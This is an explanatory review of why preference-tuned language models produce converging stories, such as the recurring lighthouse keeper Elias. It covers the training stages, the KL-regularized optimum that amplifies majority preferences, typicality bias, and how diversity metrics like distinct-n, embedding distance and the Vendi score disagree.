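# Measuring creative homogenization in preference-tuned language models

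## What preference tuning is, and what it means for stories to converge

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to write stories that resemble one another. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models available that April, using prompts as simple as "Write a story." Just over half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias, who was often the lighthouse keeper.

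The terms for this sameness differ slightly in meaning. Convergence is similarity among a set of outputs, whatever its cause. Homogenization is a loss of variety relative to a stated baseline, such as an earlier version of the model or a group of human writers. Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the many answers it could give. Many users and researchers suspect that preference tuning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from judgments of which answer is better, causes all three. Testing this requires some knowledge of how models produce text and what each stage of training changes.

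### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Based on the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of entries or more. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore differ at an early word and become different stories.

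A setting called temperature, written *T*, reshapes the probabilities before each draw. If token *i* has probability *p*ᵢ at the ordinary setting of 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ(*T*) = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

Suppose a story needs a name, and the model gives three candidates probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. These become about 99%, 1% and 0.01% at a temperature of 0.5, and about 70%, 22% and 7% at a temperature of 2. Near zero, the software picks the most likely token every time. Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the candidates.

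Raising the temperature to make stories less alike also raises the probability of every token that would make nonsense. If one sensible word holds nearly all the probability, and 50,000 unsuitable words hold one part in a hundred million each (0.05% together), raising the temperature to 2 gives the unsuitable words about five-sixths of the total. The formula also adjusts the probabilities of single tokens without taking the plot into account. Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories from ten models and found that changing the temperature had little effect on their similarity.

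### The stages of training

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict text, much of it from the web. Given the line "Write a story," a base model may continue with a story or with the rest of a school worksheet, because both follow such lines in the text it learned from.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example answers, written by people or by other models, until it reliably responds to requests. Preference tuning follows. People, or models used in their place, compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training makes answers of the favored kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgments and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the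 compared answers without a reward model. Both methods usually include a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting distribution. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty.

Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to problems such as mathematics questions. A program can check a story's length but can hardly measure its quality, so this stage's effects on fiction are mostly side effects. All training after the base model is called post-training. The order of the stages varies somewhat between developers. OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

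People who use a commercial chatbot see only the final model. If its stories are less varied than a base model's, any of these stages could have caused the difference, and early observers were wrong about which one did.

### The first reports, 2022 to 2023

The worry developed among people experimenting with OpenAI's now-obsolete GPT-3 models. In 2022 OpenAI sold access to both the original base model, davinci, and a tuned version called text-davinci-002, so anyone could compare them. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, reported the results of such a comparison in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), borrowing the phrase "mode collapse" from work on generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators.

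When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 had a pronounced peak at 97. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 repeatedly used a template saying that there is no one answer. A reader who reran the question got that kind of opening only about 36% of the time, so the published examples made the pattern look more rigid than it was. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text stayed close to the template until it became incoherent. When Janus rewrote a sentence in the middle of an answer, the continuation usually adjusted to the change and then drifted back to the old ending.

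Something similar happened with fiction. Janus had the tuned model continue a comic forum-style story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, and in sample after sample the lawyer walked out almost at once, though the wording varied. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, described a different model that staff had accidentally trained too hard to maximize an automatic score for positive sentiment. Whatever fiction prompt it received, its text ended up at a wedding party. In at least one case, the model broke off the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. This anecdote illustrates what excessive optimization can do, but it is weak evidence about tuning on human comparisons because the reward was an automatic score.

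One reader of the post offered a conjecture about the cause. A base model, on this view, is a mixture of writers with different goals:

P(text | prompt) = Σ P(goal | prompt) × P(text | goal, prompt), summed over goals

In RLHF, raters give a single verdict of better or worse, which shifts weight onto the few goals that do well on one scale of goodness. Having raters judge separately whether a text is interesting, helpful or accurate might preserve more of the goals. The single verdict assumes that human wants reduce to a single measure, an idea that RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* traces to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 and Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures. Another reader objected that no conversational goal makes 97 the best random number, so the conjecture fits the stories better than the numbers.

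Later that November, Janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. According to the company's documentation, it had used SFT on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. The best-known example of what RLHF does to a model therefore came from a model that had not been trained with RLHF. It was not a clean example of SFT either, because the top-rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models. If some of those had gone through RLHF, the fine-tuning may have copied their tendencies.

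OpenAI did use RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* (2023), a follow-up from Conjecture, ran some of the same prompts on it, and the peak at 97 was gone. Across several number prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many options and low when it sits on a few. Even davinci had someone leave in six of ten continuations of the lawyer story, although these were sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which narrows any model's output.

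Readers raised two objections, both of which apply to much of the later work. The first was that davinci was the wrong base model, because the tuned versions descended from a newer one, code-davinci-002. Adding that model left the results mixed. The second was that entropy measured token by token can miss convergence in the plot. A model could have many plausible choices at every word and write different adventures, yet still end each story at a wedding. Both posts used few prompts, most of them about random integers, so they settle little about fiction.

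### Variety among what, compared with what

The dispute over base models was a dispute about baselines, and a single baseline will not do, because "homogenization" covers at least four situations.

| Where the variety lies | What a researcher collects | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | Many answers to the same prompt | The base model, on the same task |
| One model, many prompts | Answers to different prompts | One human author's stories |
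| Many models | Each model's answers to shared prompts | Many human authors on those prompts |
| People who use models | Stories people wrote with a model's help | Stories by similar people without it |

A model can do badly on one row and tolerably on the next. Janus noticed that text-davinci-002's answers to a single prompt could be nearly identical while its answers to different prompts varied. The wedding-party model fell into the same pattern whatever the prompt. If four models each told only one story, and the four stories were different, there would be extreme similarity within each model and none across them. A model with a wide range could still make its users' writing more alike if most of them accept its first suggestion.

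Only a comparison with the base model can isolate the effect of training, but it has two weaknesses. First, some of the lost variety was never wanted. A base model that answers a request for a story with a worksheet makes the sample more varied but doesn't help the person who asked. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, the essayist Gwern Branwen warns that a simple measure of distance from ordinary web text would mostly register the loss that developers intended. Second, a recent base model may already have absorbed some of the sameness. Branwen observes in his overview *Generative AI mode collapse* that ChatGPT's output has spread so widely online, and into the data for competing models, that even models without RLHF come to imitate it.

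Human baselines raise a different problem, because novelists repeat themselves too. Someone who wrote a thousand stories to the same three-word request would surely reuse names and endings, so comparing a thousand samples from one model with stories by a thousand people is like comparing one writer with a thousand. That is a harsh test of the model's imagination, but it is about right for measuring what happens when a very large number of people get their stories from the same few models instead of from many human authors. Hatzel found that the strongest models approximate individual human stories but lack the collective range of human authors, which means that comparing the same text with one author's work or with many authors' work can give opposite answers. This also helps explain why homogenization is easy to miss, since a reader with only one competent story has nothing to compare it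 with.

### The levels at which stories match

Two stories can be alike in their words, style, names and settings, events, plot structure, or themes, and they can easily match on some of these levels while differing on others. In one invented example, Elias, an old lighthouse keeper, keeps the lamp burning after the harbor board has ordered it dark, and a lost boat finds its way home. In another, Mara, a clockmaker in a mountain village, keeps winding a tower clock that the council has condemned, and a child lost in fog follows the chimes back. The stories have different names, places, and events, and share few words beyond the ordinary ones. But in both, a solitary worker defies an order to give up an old duty, and the duty saves someone. The theme of both is the value of quiet devotion. Software that counts shared words would rate them as different, though most readers would feel they had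 read the same story twice.

If Elias instead lights the lamp to lure ships onto the rocks and splits the cargo with the harbor board, the story keeps the first version's name, setting, profession and much of its vocabulary, but the plot and theme change completely. The order of telling can vary too. A writer could keep every event but open with the boat safe in harbor and work back to the board's decision. Narratologists therefore distinguish the events in chronological order (the fabula) from the way a text presents them (the syuzhet). Theme can also change while the events stay the same, if the narrator treats the keeper's stubbornness as vanity that happened to turn out well.

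Evidence at one level is a poor guide to the others. The count of lighthouses concerns names and settings, and a model that stopped writing about lighthouses might write about clockmakers more often instead. Other complaints are about structure and theme. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes a study of more than 50,000 machine-written stories by researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind, which found that the stories over-explain their themes and favor tidy, single-track plots. Branwen likewise complains that ChatGPT steers toward a clear moral or punchline. He proposes a test in which models write shaggy-dog stories, which are meant to have no point, and other models are then asked what the point was. Closer agreement among the answers is stronger evidence that the stories have a neat moral.

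The causes may also differ by level. A handful of training examples could make one name common, while a preference for tidy endings could come from raters who reward them across many stories. If so, a study that finds why the name Elias is common may not explain the tidy endings.

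## Why optimising for preference should concentrate outputs

Preference tuning turns raters' comparisons into scores and then maximizes those scores, so a model may end up writing almost nothing but tidy endings even if raters like them only slightly more than open ones.

### From comparisons to a score

To turn raters' comparisons into a score for each answer, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives every answer *y* a reward *r*(*y*) and sets the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B at

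P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the gap between their rewards. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. An even split means a gap of zero. In RLHF, the reward model learns the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely.

A 60% majority for A can arise because six people in ten reliably prefer A, or because everyone leans slightly toward A but chooses inconsistently. The formula assigns the same rewards in both cases.

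### The penalty and the optimum

If a developer trained a model only to earn the highest average reward, its best strategy would be to give the top-scoring answer every time, however narrow that answer's lead. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, illustrate this with a 51% to 49% split in preferences, where the optimal model never gives the minority's answer. A better reward model wouldn't solve this problem. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that even if one text really is the best, nobody wants a language model that produces only that text. Ties for the top reward don't ensure variety either, because a model that always gives the same top answer scores as well as one that gives all of them, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Optimization*.

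Developers add the KL penalty partly to prevent this. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, explain that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and that it preserves variety. Write π₀(*y*) for an answer's probability before preference tuning and π(*y*) for its probability afterward. Training then tries to maximize

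Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. The distribution that maximizes the whole expression is

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for *r*(*y*), which gives β log(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*, and put the result into the objective. The objective becomes β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first part doesn't depend on the tuned model, and a divergence can't fall below zero, so the model does best when π equals π\*.

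At the optimum, an answer's probability is its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. DPO has the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express rewards in terms of probabilities, which lets developers fit the language model to the comparisons directly.

The exponential factor is never zero, so any answer that was possible at the start remains possible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. However, it guarantees only that the answer's probability stays above zero, and a story with one chance in a trillion will never turn up in practice.

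### How a small majority becomes near-unanimity

If two plots start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer the first, dividing their optimal probabilities cancels *Z* and gives odds of 1.5^(1/β) to 1 in favour of the first. At β = 1, the first plot gets 60% of the probability, the same as its share of the raters. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the first plot gets 98%.

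Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general case for two answers. If a share *p* of raters prefers an answer, its optimal probability is proportional to π₀ × *p*^(1/β). They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which means that the optimum raises the raters' shares to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. For two answers with equal starting probabilities, the formula gives these results:

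| Raters who prefer the first answer | Its probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

A version of the result also holds for longer lists of answers if a single set of rewards fits the raters' choices, with *p* now the share of raters who like an answer best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, a model at the optimum would name the leading policy more than 99.99% of the time.

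They also apply the argument to wording, arguing that even if people only slightly prefer one of two synonyms in a sentence, the optimal model will use it nearly always. The table supports this at β = 0.01 but not at 0.1, where a 51 to 49 split in people's preferences becomes only a 60 to 40 split in the model's use. Predicting what any particular model will do therefore requires knowing its β.

The optimum also depends on the starting probabilities. If the plot that 60% of raters prefer starts at 10%, the optimum gives it 14% at β = 1 and 86% at β = 0.1, so a weak penalty can turn a rare plot into the usual one. If the same plot starts at 90%, it ends up at 93% at β = 1, well above its share of the raters. Xiao and colleagues call this dependence on the starting model an algorithmic bias. It would remain even if the reward model captured people's preferences perfectly.

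Both papers attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, even though removing the penalty makes the loss worse. They argue that a single coefficient, β, controls both how strongly training encourages varied output and how closely the model must stay to its starting distribution. A developer who lowers β to let the model improve on its starting point therefore also weakens the encouragement to vary. Both papers propose training objectives that handle variety separately.

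Matching the raters' shares isn't always the right goal, though. As Rafailov and colleagues observe, a model shouldn't assert a misconception half the time because half of people believe it. Amplifying the majority can also filter out careless judgments. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in their training dataset, much of it probably noise, and their method worked best when it still favored the majority somewhat. The case for favoring the majority is strong for factual questions but weaker for fiction, where a reader who prefers the less popular ending hasn't made a mistake.

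### Weak penalties and equal rewards

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, find two common conditions under which the optimum would not be diverse even if training worked perfectly. By diverse they mean that all high-reward answers have a high probability.

Outputs can become concentrated when β is low and rewards differ. For two answers with equal starting probabilities, the logarithm of the final odds is the reward gap divided by β. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the better answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means that only about 52.5% of raters prefer the better answer. This β is at most a tenth of the values Slocum and colleagues describe as typical, which accounts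 for much of the difference between this result and the milder entries in the table.

The other condition is equal rewards combined with very unequal starting probabilities. The exponential factor is then the same for both answers and cancels, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change, whatever the value of β. A good answer that starts fifteen times as likely as another stays fifteen times as likely. This often happens in RLVR, where every correct answer typically earns 1 and every incorrect answer earns 0.

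The phrase "designed to mode collapse" fits the case of unequal rewards better than the case of equal ones. With equal rewards, the optimum doesn't spread probability over the neglected answers, but it also doesn't make the good answers any less varied than they were in the starting model. So if raters were indifferent among a hundred plots, and the reward model reflected this, optimal preference tuning would leave the mix of plots unchanged. Preference tuning causes convergence at its optimum only if some plots receive higher rewards than others, though at a low β the difference can be tiny.

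When two answers differ in both reward and starting probability, they are equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the difference between the logarithms of their starting probabilities. In a simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, GX-Chen and colleagues calculated that the optimum would switch from the initially common answer to the higher-reward one at β ≈ 0.132. The trained model did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. For the plot that starts at 10% and appeals to 60% of raters, the switch comes at β ≈ 0.18.

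### A bias toward familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a reason why equally good answers might earn unequal rewards. They argue that raters favor text that feels familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people come to like things they have seen often, and that they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. The probability that a base model gives a passage is a rough measure of how typical the passage is. The paper therefore writes the reward as

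*r*(*y*) = *r*_true(*y*) + α log π₀(*y*)

plus a noise term that cancels out later. Here *r*_true is the answer's real quality and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum turns the second term into an extra power of the starting probability:

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*r*_true(*y*)/β)

Among answers of equal quality, the last factor is constant, so the optimum raises their starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. Suppose three equally good plots start at 50%, 30% and 20%, and α equals β, so the power is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to about 66%, 24% and 11%. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.5 over whole answers. Without the bias, the three plots would keep their original shares.

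To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured each answer's typicality as its average log probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama and 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM. An answer's predicted chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality within the pair went from one standard deviation below the mean to one above. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower estimates of α, from 0.46 to 0.49.

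*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a simpler test on 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. Five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one about 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the datasets, so that part of the result doesn't measure human preferences.

These results are good evidence that raters tend to choose typical answers, but weaker evidence that they like typicality for its own sake. Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity and organization, and a clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful. Correctness is also a reasonable stand-in for quality for factual questions, but it means little for a story.

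The estimate also doesn't fit directly into the formula for the optimum. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power would be 6.7, and the three plots would end up at about 97%, 3% and 0.2%. But the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, while the estimate of α is based on the average per token. In a story of 500 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to a weight of about 0.001 on the total, which makes the power roughly 1.01. If one story's average log probability per token is 0.1 higher than another's, the bias still multiplies its odds by about 1.8 at β = 0.1, which is a noticeable tilt but far from a collapse. The formula also assumes that familiarity is measured under the same model that tuning starts from, whereas preference tuning usually starts from the SFT model.

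Majority amplification can make raters' favorite plots dominant even if they were rare before tuning, whereas typicality bias makes already common plots more common. If the plots that dominate after tuning were rare in the starting model, typicality bias can't be the main explanation.

### What the theory leaves out

These results all describe an optimum, and training can stop before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI limited the problem by ending training early, which moderates the bias without removing its source. GX-Chen and colleagues tested ordinary reinforcement learning on a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, using real user prompts and a reward model. With two standard algorithms, a score for variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.193, while variety in word sequences rose and the average number of distinct answers barely changed. This loss is much milder than one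 would expect from the table.

Training can also concentrate outputs more than the optimum would. In another of their experiments, a model earned the same reward for answering "1" or "2" in the correct format. The optimum would have kept the starting ratio between the two numbers. Yet across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving a single number, usually 1, which had been more likely at the start.

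*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes mode collapse to the way probabilities change during training when the goal is the highest expected reward, and argues that weak penalties and too little exploration don't fully explain it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that can't represent the optimum exactly. It predicts that when β is small, training tends toward a narrow model that reliably gives valid answers, because any gain in the share of valid answers outweighs closeness to the starting model. The prediction is qualitative, with no estimate of the effect's size.

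In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) provide more direct evidence that β matters in practice. They trained models to favor one side of cultural-value questions, such as individualism over collectivism. Under both RLHF and DPO, a weaker penalty made the trained side more dominant. However, the training questions were multiple choice, and in the main runs the data always favored the same side. The experiments therefore show the effect of a weak penalty more clearly than they show a narrow majority growing into a large one.

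The formula applies to complete texts, but the examples above treat each plot as a single answer. Many texts can have the same plot, and the plot's probability is the sum of their probabilities. If the reward depended only on the plot, the formula would apply to plots unchanged. If it depended only on the prose, and every plot had the same mix of good and bad prose, the wording would converge while the plots kept their original probabilities.

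Real rewards depend on both the plot and how it is told, and at a low β the best tellings affect a plot's probability far more than the average ones. Suppose two plots start out equally likely. Every telling of the first earns the same reward. Half the tellings of the second would beat the first plot with 60% of raters, and the other half with only 40%. On average, raters favor neither plot, but the second gets 52% of the probability at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.1. A plot can therefore become dominant because the model sometimes tells it very well, even if readers don't prefer that plot in general.

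The formula also applies to only one prompt at a time. It can explain why a model repeats itself when a user asks for the same story again. To explain why similar characters appear in response to different prompts, or in models from different companies, we also have to assume that the same features earn high rewards across prompts, or that the models started with similar tendencies.

Finally, the theory takes π₀ as given, and π₀ is normally the distribution after SFT. SFT's own optimum can be narrower still. Dierking and colleagues point out that if the training data contains a single target answer for each prompt, a sufficiently flexible model does best by giving that answer with probability 1. Data with many different answers to each prompt would not have this effect. Any variety the model loses during SFT is already missing from π₀ when preference tuning begins. Researchers can measure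 this loss by comparing checkpoints.

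## Measures of word and meaning diversity, and why they disagree

Researchers compare checkpoints by measuring how varied their stories are, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. In one study, stories from preference-tuned models scored slightly higher than those from other models for variety in wording but much lower for variety in content.

*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) scored the output of six models for variety in vocabulary, grammar and meaning. The vocabulary scores had almost no correlation with the grammar scores (0.13) or the meaning scores (−0.14), while the grammar and meaning scores were moderately correlated (0.55). Less varied vocabulary is therefore weak evidence of less varied meaning, and vice versa.

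### Counting words and phrases

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Distinct-*n* is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams. "The lamp burned and the lamp burned" has seven words, four of them different, so its distinct-1 is 4/7, or 0.57. It has six two-word runs, four of them different, so its distinct-2 is 4/6, or 0.67.

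Longer texts get lower scores because writers keep reusing common words. If tuning makes a model's stories longer, distinct-*n* can fall even though the writing is no more repetitive. Guo and colleagues deal with this by sampling the same number of n-grams, 40,000, from every set. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) deal with it by dividing the number of different n-grams by the number that random draws would produce. For a vocabulary of *V* possible n-grams and a text containing *C* of them,

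EAD = different n-grams / (*V* × (1 − (1 − 1/*V*)^*C*))

EAD removes only part of the length penalty. Suppose a 500-word story uses 250 different words and a 2,000-word story uses 575. Distinct-1 falls from 0.50 to 0.29. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, EAD falls nearly as much, from 0.51 to 0.32, because writers repeat common words far more than random draws from the vocabulary would.

The compression ratio is a file's original size divided by its size after compression with an ordinary program such as gzip. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence, so a higher ratio means more repetition. Unlike distinct-*n*, the ratio captures repeated phrases of any length. But gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,500 words of English. If a researcher puts a hundred 1,000-word stories into one file, gzip won't detect that a sentence in the first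 story is repeated in the fiftieth.

All of these measures depend on exact wording. In *Are all LLMs the same?*, Kayser-Bril (2025) asked chatbots for timelines of world history and gives the example of two entries that describe the same event without sharing a word, "First successful atomic bomb used in warfare" and "Enola Gay takes off for Hiroshima." Kayser-Bril could match events by their dates, but stories have no equivalent identifier.

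A language model can serve as a compressor that detects more than exact repetition. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (*I've Seen How This Goes*, 2026) run several texts through a base model in sequence and use its probabilities to calculate how surprising each text is given the ones before it. Shared patterns make later texts easier to predict, whether the pattern is a phrase or a type of ending. On OLMo 2 7B, an open model, their diversity score fell at every stage from the base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The score doesn't show which patterns the texts share, so a fall could reflect style as easily as plot.

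### Comparing meanings

Most measures of content use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model whose training places texts with similar meanings close together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Mean pairwise embedding distance is the average, over all pairs of texts, of

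1 − cosine similarity

This measure can detect a paraphrase that distinct-*n* would count as new. But it reduces a whole set to one average, so very different sets can get the same score.

Another approach uses an inference classifier, a model that takes two passages and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A common scheme gives a pair +1 for a contradiction, 0 for neither and −1 for an implication, then adds up the scores. This suits short replies in conversation, where "I love jazz" and "I can't stand music" are different answers, but it suits fiction poorly because stories can differ without contradicting each other. A story in which Elias tends a lighthouse doesn't contradict one in which Mara winds a clock, so the pair scores 0 however much the plots differ. Two nearly identical stories about Elias can score +1 if the lamp goes out in only one.

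### The Vendi score

The Vendi score, introduced in 2022, turns similarities into an effective number, which is the number of equally common, wholly distinct items that would give the same variety as the set measured. The calculation starts with a table of the similarities between every pair of texts, with each text's similarity to itself set to 1. Dividing the table by the number of texts, *n*, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1. They act as the shares of the set that belong to each independent kind of text. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

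Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Suppose a set has three stories, of which the first two are identical and the third is unrelated. Divided by 3, the table of similarities is

| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Story 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Story 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Multiplying this matrix by the vector (1, 1, 0) gives (2/3, 2/3, 0), which is 2/3 times the same vector, so 2/3 is an eigenvalue. Multiplying it by (0, 0, 1) gives (0, 0, 1/3), so 1/3 is also an eigenvalue. The remaining eigenvalue is 0 because the second story repeats the first. The entropy is −(2/3) log(2/3) − (1/3) log(1/3), or about 0.64, and its exponential, the score, is about 1.9. The score is slightly below 2, the number of different stories, because one story is twice as common as the other.

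The Vendi score can distinguish between sets that have the same average distance. For example, a set of a hundred stories might contain fifty copies each of two unrelated stories. About half of all pairs are then identical and the rest have zero similarity, so the average distance is about 0.5. A second set of a hundred stories could have a similarity of exactly 0.5 between every pair, which also gives an average distance of 0.5. The Vendi score is 2 for the first set and about 19 for the second.

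The result still depends on the similarities that go into the table. Embeddings of unrelated stories rarely have a similarity of zero, because the stories are all English narrative prose. If the third story in the example had a similarity of 0.5 to the others, the score would drop from 1.9 to 1.7. Three different stories with similarities of 0.5 to one another would score only 2.4, so a Vendi score isn't a count of the plots in a set. Scores from different embedding models also aren't comparable.

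### Topic, style and plot in one number

An embedding summarizes everything about a text together. The earlier story of Elias, who keeps his lamp burning against orders and saves a boat, has the same plot as the story of Mara and the tower clock. The version in which Elias lures ships onto the rocks has the same setting as the first Elias story but a different plot. As an illustration, assume that topic makes up 60% of an embedding, style 25% and plot 15%, and that two stories' similarity is the sum of the parts they share. If all three stories have the same style, the two Elias stories share topic and style, so their similarity is 0.85. The first Elias story and the Mara story share style and plot, so their similarity is only 0.40.

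The weights are invented, and real embeddings don't divide so neatly. But most sentences in a story mention its people, places and objects, and few describe the plot's structure, so topic probably has a large influence on the embedding. With weights like these, a model that wrote a hundred different plots about lighthouses would look more repetitive than one that set the same plot in a hundred places.

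Small embedding models such as all-MiniLM also process only the first few hundred tokens of a text by default. Unless researchers split a longer story into parts, its ending doesn't affect its embedding, so the measure can't detect tidy endings.

Researchers can narrow what they compare. Hatzel embeds narrative components instead of relying on whole texts. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) reports embedding distance, the Vendi score, an inference-based score and a separate measure of narrative structure. *RISE-RL* (2026) instead has a language model compare two sets of six responses, with instructions to look for differences in wording, perspective, tone and imagery but not to require different plots or themes. A model could therefore score better while telling the same story every time, which would be fine for a study of style but misleading in a study of plot.

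### How well the scores match people's judgments

In 2021, Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant carried out the first systematic test of diversity measures. They distinguished variety of form from variety of content, and found that people were substantially better than automatic measures at estimating variety of content. They also found that sampling settings such as temperature mostly changed the form of the output and not its meaning, which fits Hatzel's later result for stories. According to Guo and colleagues, Tevet and Berant found that people struggle to judge the diversity of sets with more than ten responses, so nobody can reliably rate the diversity of a thousand stories by reading them.

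Newer checks haven't removed the gap. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) had three people rate 30 sets of five stories from each of three models, scoring each set from 1 to 5 for quality and for diversity. The paper's own diversity score matched the ratings better than cosine distance did, particularly in how it ranked the models, but a ranking of only three models is slim evidence. Raters scored one model, DivLM, 31% higher on diversity than another, DDPO, while the difference on the automatic score was 10.5%.

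The paper suggests that people may hesitate to call a set of stories diverse when the stories are poor. If so, human ratings of diversity partly measure quality, and an automatic score that also partly measures quality could predict those ratings better while measuring variety less well.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares seven automatic measures with people's ratings of individual short stories. None aligned strongly with the ratings overall, and EAD had weak negative correlations with surprise, originality and value. One explanation the paper offers is that a very varied vocabulary can make a story less coherent. These results concern the creativity of single stories, though, and an unoriginal story can still differ from the others in its set.

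Even a diversity score that matched people's judgments perfectly would not show how varied people's own stories would have been. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) points out that finding this out requires a comparison with human work.

### The dispute over novel phrasing

Some researchers compare a model's text with existing text instead of with its other answers. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, search a corpus of 900 million web documents for runs of words that also appear in a given text. For a minimum length *L*, they calculate the share of the text's words that fall outside every matching run of *L* or more words. If the only match of five or more words in a ten-word sentence is a six-word run, the share is 0.4 for *L* = 5 and 1 for *L* = 7. Their Creativity Index sums these shares over a range of lengths, so higher values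 mean more original wording.

Lu and colleagues compared GPT-3, Llama 2 and OLMo base models with their tuned counterparts. The tuned models scored lower on an index of novel writing, by an average of 30.1% when only exact matches counted and 8.9% when close paraphrases also counted. Lu and colleagues suggest that tuning taught the models a style that people like, which reduced variety in the text's surface form. The smaller drop fits this explanation, since a change in content should still have shown up when paraphrases counted.

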